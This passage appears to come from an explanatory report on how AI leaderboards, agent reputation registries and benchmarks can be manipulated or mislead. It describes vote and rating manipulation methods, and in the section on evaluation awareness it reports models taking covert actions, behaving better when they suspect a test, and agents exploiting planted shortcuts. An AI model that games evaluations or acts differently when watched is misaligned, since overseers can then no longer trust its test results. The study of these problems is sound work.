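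LMArena's 11-point figure leaves out the real differences between versions, while the simulation by Singh and colleagues includes them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, argues that the best of many versions may lead because of luck or because voters prefer it, and that only the luck is a flaw in the ranking. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 6 points. The top-scoring version will then score about 42 points above the average, and about 38 of those points will come from real differences between versions.

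This practice does little harm to a user who wants the model voters like best, if the developer releases the version it tested. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed this at the time. The practice matters more to someone comparing developers, because a developer that can choose among 27 versions may outrank a rival that enters only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. According to The Decoder, LMArena defended pre-release testing as a legitimate way to find out which version people prefer.

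The two sides also disagree about whether the rules favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that only some developers knew about. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as the site can handle, and that large laboratories enter more because they develop more. The votes can show who entered private versions, but not who knew they were allowed to. They also can't show why Meta entered 27, because the record would look the same whether the company was looking for a lucky score or choosing between real candidates.

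### Training data and retired models

Private testing also gives a developer more of the site's prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixes with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

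| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data did not improve performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show that the models would gain as much with human voters. This objection is fair, although ArenaHard rankings have closely matched those on the live site. The experiment also does not show that any company trained on its Arena data in this way.

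The ranking can also change when the site stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common over time. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. When they retired D halfway through, it had few chances to win on the second kind of task. B therefore ranked higher than it would have if D had stayed, and the order of all four models changed without any vote manipulation.

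### What the site changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena did not promise either, but said it would mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

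The policy Arena (2026) published on 30 April goes further in some respects. Any model tested anonymously now has a preliminary score until it receives enough votes after its release, however many versions the developer tried. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score listed before its model is public must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But developers may still test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions and does not require the site to publish all their scores.

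A score based only on votes cast after the developer chose a version isn't biased by the luck that helped that version get chosen. If the site pools these votes with the old ones, the bias shrinks only gradually. For example, if a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high, adding 2,000 new votes would still leave it about 7 points too high.

### How votes on other models move a rank

Developers and their supporters could also manipulate the votes directly. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Bradley-Terry rankings share the weaknesses of the Borda count, an old election rule. Each voter ranks all $n$ candidates and gives $n$ points to the first, $n-1$ to the second and so on. A candidate's total therefore depends on how she does on average against all the others, including those with no chance of winning.

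The Bradley-Terry method chooses strengths so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models meets equally often, this ranks models by average win rate, as the Borda count ranks candidates. Suppose voters prefer model B to model A 55% of the time, and the two models do as follows against two weaker models, C and D.

| | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Average | Average with two extra copies of C |
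|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 90% | 50% | 61.7% | 73.0% |
| B | 55% | 70% | 80% | 68.3% | 69.0% |

Model B ranks above model A at first. A's developer can reverse this by entering two copies of model C, which A beats more often than B does. Voters still prefer B to A, and every vote is honest. This works because one strength score per model cannot describe all these results. If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, a model's estimated strength would be the same, apart from luck, whichever opponents it faced.

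Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways of exploiting this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

In *strategic voting*, the manipulator votes for the target model A whenever it appears. When it doesn't, he votes for the worse of the two answers. Rivals stronger than A then lose comparisons they should have won, and A rises in the ranking even though it wasn't in those comparisons. Another method, which needs more computation, recalculates the whole ranking for each possible vote and casts the vote that helps A most.

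In *strategic nomination*, he enters up to ten copies of another model that A beats unusually often, as in the example above.

In *strategic prompting*, someone trying to raise a model's rank votes honestly but asks questions in a language in which the model does well compared with its rivals. One model rose from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian, and another from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. When Fleisig and colleagues grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of by language, models rose by up to 14 places.

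| Method | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Strategic voting, recalculating the ranking | 20 places |
| Strategic voting by the simple rule | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting combined | 45 places |

These are the best results for any model. Nomination typically raised a model by one to seven places, and the combined method raised only nine models by more than ten. Models were easiest to move when many rivals scored just above them, because a small gain in score then carried them past several.

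### Could anyone do this on the live site?

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues reworked past votes instead of attacking a live ranking. Their results show how the ranking formula would respond to manipulation, but not whether a manipulator could avoid detection or whether anyone has tried.

A strategic voter also has to recognise the target model, which the site shows without a name. For models whose weights are public, Fleisig and colleagues calculated how likely each candidate model was to produce the exact wording of an answer, and picked the most likely one. More than 80% of these identifications were correct. For models available only through their developers' services, they compared the answer with a new one from each candidate. This method was right roughly 40 to 50% of the time, which is still better than guessing.

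The result for strategic prompting probably overstates how well it works. Fleisig and colleagues picked the language in which the target ranked highest, required only 20 past comparisons in that language, and then added copies of those comparisons to the data. With so few comparisons and many languages to choose from, the target's rank in its best language is likely to be partly luck. Copying the comparisons repeats that luck, while collecting new votes would not.

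Manipulating a ranking also takes many votes. Strategic voting and prompting used up to 10,000 extra votes, or a tenth of the data, although fewer than 2,000 were enough to raise some models by two or three places. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the ranking. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million, so a similar effect there might take 500,000. Smaller rankings, such as those for coding or search, are easier to manipulate.

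If the leading models are almost tied, very few votes can decide which comes first. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the most influential votes among 57,477 in an Arena data set. Reversing three votes, or deleting five, changed which model came first. But on average across their data sets, it took about 13 times as many changes to put a lower-ranked model ahead by more than the margin of error. Changing votes at random had almost no effect on the overall ranking. A reader who treats models with overlapping margins as tied is therefore much harder to mislead than one who looks only at the order.

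### Protecting the vote

Strategic voting and strategic prompting need different defences. To make strategic voting harder, Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting. A group of voters can still get around these measures by splitting the votes among themselves. A site can limit strategic prompting by giving each group of prompts a fixed weight, so that a thousand extra questions in Hungarian don't make Hungarian count for more, but a manipulator can still choose a type of prompt that the site doesn't track.

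To limit strategic nomination, a site can refuse to accept many similar models at once or change its formula. Fleisig and colleagues tried giving full weight to wins by the top model, half weight to wins by the second, a third to wins by the third, and so on. This reduced the largest rise due to nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

In the Pacific, Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, while Nauru uses a version with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, politicians in Kiribati have used strategic voting and strategic nomination effectively, but the same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru. The two countries differ in other ways too, so the difference in weights may not be the only reason.

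### A registry where AI agents rate one another

Arena's operator can block suspicious voters, but registries built on the ERC-8004 standard have no such gatekeeper. The standard lets AI agents register an identity on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that no single party controls, and lets others post feedback about them. An agent can check another's feedback before hiring it. The registries opened in January 2026.

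Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and feedback on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service.

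The registry prevents owners and operators from rating their own agents, but it checks only the address that posts the rating. An owner can therefore open a new account, put a little money in it and post a rating from there. Accounts that one party runs and presents as independent are called *Sybil identities*. They can distort any system that counts accounts instead of people, and on a blockchain anyone can create as many as they like.

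Faking a rating costs very little. A rating needs no proof of purchase, and the median fee for posting one was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The registry also accepts numbers far outside any normal rating scale. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single rating of

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves its average to any target $\tau$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. A limit of 100 per rating would stop this trick, but most agents have so few ratings that it would hardly protect them. Even with such a limit, the median agent with ratings on a 0–100 scale would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

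According to the standard, a simple average is vulnerable to Sybil identities, so users are expected to choose which reviewers to trust or rely on other services to judge them. Xiong and colleagues found that these services do not yet exist in the form the standard assumes, and that existing ones still draw on the same feedback.

### How the study inferred Sybil behaviour

A blockchain publicly shows where an account's money came from, but not who owns the account. A new account needs currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked up which account had first sent money to each reviewer. They traced these payments back to their source and grouped reviewers with a common source, even across blockchains. They left out sources that were smart contracts (programs that hold and send money automatically), because many unrelated people may use the same one.

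| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money is evidence of coordination, but not proof. People who withdraw currency from the same exchange can have the same first funder, and so can customers whose accounts were opened by the same company. The second explanation is realistic here, because Xiong and colleagues found companies that registered agents in bulk and passed them on to thousands of separate addresses. Checking for shared funders can also miss Sybil identities, because a careful manipulator can fund each account from a different source.

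The flagged accounts' behaviour is further evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents, and 73% of these ratings were exactly 70. On Base, a smart contract funded 80 accounts, which Xiong and colleagues traced to one operator. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction, which would be very unlikely if they were independent customers.

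But it is less clear what the people behind these accounts wanted. For agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points, as one would expect from self-promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered it by 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. The lower scores could come from attacks on rivals or from an automated service that gives nearly every agent a 70. Xiong and colleagues say the patterns look more like automated seeding of reputations than independent reviews, which would suggest coordination but doesn't establish a motive.

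They also did not measure whether the ratings changed anyone's decisions. On Base, the median agent with attributable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of a manipulated rating. Faking a rating is therefore cheap compared with an agent's income, but a manipulator gains only if the rating brings in business that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

### Making false ratings expensive

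Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use a median or trimmed average instead of a simple average, and limit the weight of any one reviewer or group of reviewers with the same funder. A median is much harder to move because a manipulator has to control about half the ratings. But flagged reviewers already supply more than 90% of the ratings on two of the three blockchains, so a median would not help there without the limit on groups.

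Xiong and colleagues also recommend that each rating refer to a payment or a completed task. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings refer to neither. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there usually accept, though some may have used free services or paid in another way. Proof of payment would make false ratings more expensive, but an owner could still pay his own agent through a second account and get most of the money back. The researchers therefore also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating, or that ratings count in proportion to the amounts paid.

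*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting what a buyer can lose instead of cleaning up the scores. Each agent limits how much it will risk on the agents it knows, and payments to strangers must fit within these limits along a chain of acquaintances. If a dishonest agent creates a thousand Sybil identities that vouch for one another, the honest agents' limits for the group stay the same. The drawback is that an honest newcomer whom nobody knows can't get any trust either.

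### Detecting fake reviews from who gains

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) studied the motive to fake reviews without having to identify any fake ones. They compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through it, and on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post. Faking a review should therefore be much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

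A hotel might have better reviews on one site because the two sites attract different travellers, so the study also compared hotels with different incentives to post fake reviews. The owner of a single independent hotel has a lot to gain from a few fake reviews, while a large chain has less to gain from each one and more to lose if someone finds out. Independent hotels whose owners had only one hotel had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than chain hotels did. Their neighbours had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor, again relative to Expedia. Differences in travellers' tastes might explain the first result, but it is hard to see why they would make a hotel's reviews depend on who owns the hotel next door.

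This design gives much better evidence of intent than the blockchain study because it links the suspicious reviews to the businesses that would benefit from them. But it applies only to groups, so it cannot show that any particular hotel cheated. The same approach could be tried on ERC-8004 by comparing ratings with and without proof of payment, but at most 0.6% of ratings on any of the three blockchains have such proof.

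### Scores without a measure of quality

Each hotel's quality is the same on both sites, so it cancels out and the hotel comparison doesn't need to measure it. Testing whether a score tracks quality, however, requires another measure to compare the score with. Arena's votes record only which answer people preferred, so even millions of them cannot show whether that answer was right.

Xiong and colleagues partially checked whether ratings reflected a stable ability by comparing the scores of agents rated on two blockchains. If they did, agents with high scores on one should tend to have high scores on the other. The correlation was 0.05 among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.14 among 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base, a sample too small to distinguish this from zero or from a moderate correlation.

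Such low correlations may have causes other than manipulation. Nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Reviewers also enter different kinds of values in the same field, including response times in milliseconds, revenue in dollars and ratings out of 5 or 100. Whatever the cause, a buyer could not have used an agent's score on one blockchain to predict its score on the other.

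The ERC-8004 standard provides for a better measure, a third registry in which independent validators would check whether an agent had done its work correctly, for example by running the task again, and record the result. By May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had found no working version of this registry on any of the three blockchains.

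## Telling imitation from competence

A validator who reran an AI agent's task could confirm that the answer was right, but couldn't tell whether the agent had worked it out or copied it. The difference doesn't matter to a buyer who needs only that answer, but it does to one who will later need answers the agent can't copy. Philosophers have considered the extreme case, asking whether an imitation that could answer every possible question would still lack anything.

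### A machine that looks up its conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that it would. He began with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One weakness of the test is that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

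Block wanted an argument that did not depend on gullible judges, so he granted his opponents, the behaviourists, a perfect standard for what counts as a sensible reply. As he described their view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He then described a machine that has this capacity.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a huge team lists every one in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that start with those three sentences, and so on.

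This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would deserve the credit for its own answers, even though people designed it. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

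He also imagines a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. He is certain to draw both games or win one and lose one, so he will score one point out of two without understanding chess. A forecaster who copies the crowd's median earns his score in a similar way.

A behaviourist can reply that the machine's defect does show in its behaviour, because it cannot continue the conversation once the hour is up. Block answers that no person could pass a 500-year Turing test either, so a definition that required unlimited conversation would exclude humans.

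Another objection is that the machine could never exist. Block roughly estimates that an hour's test would require $10^{1500}$ stored conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that behaviourists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely conceivable machine can refute. If they add that an intelligent system must not need so many stored conversations, they concede his point that intelligence depends partly on how a system works inside.

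The argument seems to succeed against the behaviourist definition. But people who rely on scores need evidence about agents that can exist, so the size of the machine matters a lot to them.

### How long could it keep going?

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts Block's logic but calculates that a short conversation would expose any memorising machine that could physically exist. The machine needs an entry for everything the judge might say, so its memory has to grow exponentially with the length of the test. Shieber assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word and that people speak about 200 words a minute, which makes 16.7 bits per second. A machine that can store $N$ bits can then keep going for at most

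$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7}\ \text{seconds}$$

Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the following limits. Most of its calculations assume, very generously, that the machine can store one bit in every cube with sides of one Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres.

| Size and density of the memory | Longest test |
|---|---|
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
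| One mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| The Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| The universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |

Doubling the memory adds only 0.06 seconds. The figure for the universe also ignores the time signals need to cross it, and allowing for this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

The judge also needs enough conversations to rule out luck. Suppose she chooses their content at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. By Shieber's formula, a machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would pass a test of $k$ conversations with probability at most $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 when $k$ is 100.

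The argument works only if the judge is free to ask anything. A machine that faces a fixed public list of 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 stored answers, so a perfect score on a published benchmark does not rule out memorisation. Shieber also points out that a Turing test convinces only the judge who ran it. Someone who reads the transcript can't rule out that the judge and the developer agreed on the questions beforehand.

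Even an unrestricted test excludes only pure memorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that other ways of simulating intelligence may be physically possible. Block suggested that a smaller store of conversations, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might match an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. A machine could also pass each question on to a person in another room.

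In practice, imitators usually cover a limited range, and they matter because they fail outside it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table up to 12 × 12, which contains every product in that range but not 13 × 12.

### Models that learned to sound like ChatGPT

In 2023 several groups trained small, freely available language models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They started with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including Meta's LLaMA, and trained them on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations that users had made public.

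About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The models did much worse on questions whose answers could be checked. Training on ChatGPT's general conversations lowered their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also trained models on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of this test, and those models improved.

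| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the factual questions closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT, which scored 31, while training on the general conversations widened the gap to 16. The researchers think training on a conversational style conflicts with the short answers these tests require, so part of that drop may not reflect lost knowledge. But the general conversations also did not improve the models' scores on the other two tests, which covered academic subjects and programming.

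The raters were probably responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time. After the most imitation training, this rose to 81%, nearly matching ChatGPT's own rate when it was asked the same question again (83%). The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

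The choice of prompts may also have favoured the imitations. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming questions because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably. They also used GPT-4 as a second judge, which rated the imitations slightly lower than the crowd workers did but showed the same trends.

They concluded that developers could not close the gap cheaply by imitation and should build better base models instead. This applied only to the methods of the time. They had trained small models to reproduce finished answers and acknowledged that more advanced methods might work better.

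### Copying the working

Training one model on another's output, called *distillation*, has since transferred much more ability, especially when the output includes the reasoning behind each answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, from its reasoning model R1. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers.

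Both versions started from the same base model, so contest problems memorised during its original training are unlikely to explain this difference. The worked solutions could still have included similar problems.

A few examples can be enough to raise a model's score. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models, and the number of AIME problems it solved rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. So few examples cannot contain much mathematics, and they probably taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues described their own training similarly, as helping a model extract knowledge it already had.

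Copied reasoning can therefore do what copied answers cannot. A pupil who memorises the products up to 12 × 12 can't multiply 13 by 12, but one who copies out enough worked examples of long multiplication may learn a method that works for any numbers. She is no longer a mimic, even though she learned everything by imitation. Knowing that a developer distilled its model from a rival's doesn't tell a user whether the model is competent. (How far such an ability carries over to other kinds of task is a separate question.)

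### Questions that the imitator has not prepared for

The most direct way to detect a mimic is to ask about something it is unlikely to have copied. Suppose an expert answers 90% of such questions correctly and a mimic answers 40%. If Alice asks ten questions and requires at least seven correct answers, the expert passes 98.7% of the time and the mimic 5.5%. But Alice has to guess what the mimic has copied. If each question has a 50% chance of being about copied material, and the mimic answers those questions as well as the expert does, it passes 51% of the time.

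Alice can also wrongly reject an expert by asking about things outside the expert's field. She can reduce this risk by giving the same questions to people whose competence she doesn't doubt. If they fail too, the questions don't help identify a mimic.

Alice can also ask for the same knowledge in a different form. If a candidate has explained a statistical method, she can ask him to apply it to a small set of numbers or to find the mistake in a faulty explanation. Someone who has only memorised the explanation will probably struggle. But people can have an ability in only one form. Native speakers, for example, use grammar correctly without being able to state the rules. The second form therefore has to be one that Alice needs or that competent people can usually manage.

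### Checking for copied text

An imitator that copies word for word leaves evidence in its answers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six language models to write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers. They scored each result with a program that measures how similar two texts are in style. In tests on human-written reviews, the program rated a pair by the same person as more similar than a pair by different people about 96% of the time.

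Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first by this measure and Claude Opus second. Gupta and Ishihara then counted the sentences each model had copied exactly from the reviews it was given. As a baseline, they split each human author's reviews into two groups and counted the sentences that appeared in both.

| Writer | Exact matches, simple prompt | Exact matches, prompt that forbids copying |
|---|---|---|
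| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 | 690 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 | 47 |
| Claude Opus | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Human authors | 58 | not applicable |

Gemini had largely reused the authors' sentences instead of learning to write like them. Gupta and Ishihara consider Claude Opus the better example of real imitation, although many of its reviews did not resemble the target author's. They had chosen authors whose style was unusually consistent, and most of the models imitated consistent authors more easily.

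The human baseline is important because people repeat themselves. A checker who treated any repeated sentence as proof of copying would wrongly flag authors who reused sentences from their own reviews. Checking for exact matches also misses an imitator who changes a few words. In one case, Gemini kept an author's sentence about how hard it was to get a company to add a feature, but replaced the company's name with "the developers".

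### Improbable answers and vanishing gains

Answers on multiple-choice tests can form suspicious patterns, even though there are no sentences to compare. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used such patterns to look for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools, who could raise scores by changing pupils' answer sheets after the test.

They looked for two signs. One was an unusual pattern of answers within a class, such as many pupils giving the same answers to several consecutive questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher in a hurry might produce such a pattern by filling in the same block of answers on many sheets. The other was a sharp rise in a class's scores one year, followed by little gain or a fall the next. Real learning should mostly last, but altered answers don't help pupils on the next year's test.

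Each sign has innocent explanations. Pupils with the same teacher may learn the same mistaken method and give the same wrong answers, and a class that was unusually lucky one year will tend to score lower the next. Both signs together are much harder to explain innocently. If each sign appeared in 5% of honest classes and the two were independent, only 1 honest class in 400 would show both.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classes each year. The figure is a minimum because their method would miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers on each sheet.

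Such a method can give a good estimate for a whole city and still flag many innocent teachers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes cheat, and the method catches 30 of them but also flags 1% of the honest classes. About a quarter of the roughly 40 flagged classes would be innocent.

In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003), Jacob and Levitt report that the Chicago authorities checked the suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes in the spring of 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classes their method had marked as likely cheaters. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept their gains, and so did randomly chosen classes. This is strong evidence because Jacob and Levitt had made their predictions before the retest, and the other classes' results showed that the retest was not unusually hard.

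### Watching how the answer is produced

Block's argument suggests a more direct check, which is to look at the process itself. Anyone who watched Jones carry moves from one chessboard to the other would know at once how he played so well. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind, which compares the range of a system's responses with the amount of storage it uses. For a table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each, it comes to

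$$\frac{\log_2 m}{mb}$$

A table with 1,000 entries of 100 bits each scores about 0.0001, and larger tables score lower, however convincing their answers are. An outsider usually can't calculate the score for a commercial product because the seller doesn't reveal how the product works.

Testers can often read a log of an AI agent's actions or its written reasoning. This helps when the agent copies openly, but these records may leave out important details, as they often did when agents took shortcuts that Prasad and colleagues had planted.

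Inspecting the process can also lead a tester to mistake competence for imitation. A doctor who looks up a dosage could be taken for a mimic, even though she knows what to look up and how to use it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's worked solutions, makes the opposite error more likely, because the trained model can write steps that look like careful reasoning even when it can't solve the problem. A tester can check whether the steps matter by changing one of them and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

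### Good conduct during a test

An agent can also imitate good conduct, as the dishonest seller did for 99 deals. An AI system can do the same by behaving well when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

If a model can often tell when it is being tested, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests can hide a much higher rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. If the only effect of further training is that it recognises 98% of tests, that rate will fall to 0.2%. The model will seem ten times better behaved, although its conduct in ordinary use has not changed.

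OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to consider, before acting, rules against covert actions such as withholding relevant information from a user. The training greatly reduced covert actions in tests but did not eliminate them. It also made the models more likely to write in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

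The researchers then altered the models' reasoning to make them more or less aware that they were being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test than when they did not. This is better evidence of an effect than a correlation, which could arise if the most recognisable tests were also the easiest to pass. The researchers could not rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement, so the drop in covert actions may overstate how much the models' conduct would improve outside tests.

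Later system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that developers publish with new models, describe the same difficulty. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the model often wrote that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Apollo Research saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

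Counting such remarks can understate or overstate how much awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, or may write that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. To measure the effect, testers have to compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion, as Apollo and OpenAI did.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of ordinary use. This works best for common situations, because the records contain plenty of examples. It is harder for rare, high-stakes situations, such as a model's first chance to disable the software that monitors it, because the records contain few examples and an invented one may be recognisable as a test.

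## Telling narrow preparation from general ability

An agent can take a test honestly, without copying answers or exploiting shortcuts, and still disappoint its users because its ability is narrow. A model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice science questions may be very good at them but no better than before at planning an experiment. Its users need to know how well its score predicts its performance on other tasks.

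### One benchmark or twelve

Suppose agent $i$ gets the following score on benchmark $j$:

$$S_{ij} = m_j + g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $m_j$ is the average score on the benchmark and $g_i$ is the agent's general ability. The last term, $u_{ij}$, is how much better or worse the agent does on this benchmark than expected from its general ability, perhaps because it has practised the topic or the format. We can leave out luck by assuming every benchmark is long.

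If general ability has a variance of 4 across agents and local advantage has a variance of 12, general ability accounts for 4/16, or 25%, of the variance in scores on a single benchmark. An agent that scores 8 points above average is then probably only about 2 points above average in general ability. Adding more questions to the same benchmark doesn't help, because the agent's local advantage applies to those questions too.

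Averaging over different benchmarks does help. If the local parts are independent, the average of twelve benchmarks has a local variance of 12/12 = 1, so general ability accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of its variance. An average lead of 8 points then implies a lead of about 6.4 points in general ability.

This calculation fails if the benchmarks resemble each other. Twelve multiple-choice tests all reward an agent that has practised multiple-choice questions. If the local parts have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the share for $k$ benchmarks is

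$$\frac{4}{4 + 12\,\dfrac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, general ability accounts for only 38% of the variance in the average of twelve benchmarks, and adding more such benchmarks cannot raise the share above 40%. The record also looks more convincing than before, because the correlation between any two benchmarks rises from 0.25 to about 0.63. Someone who attributed all of that correlation to general ability would put the share at 95%.

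Averaging also fails if a developer prepares for all twelve benchmarks. If preparation adds 6 points to each score, it adds 6 points to the average, however different the benchmarks are.

### New questions of the same kind

To find out whether an agent has adapted to particular questions, a tester can write new ones in the same way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs on which researchers had tested image-recognition programs for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

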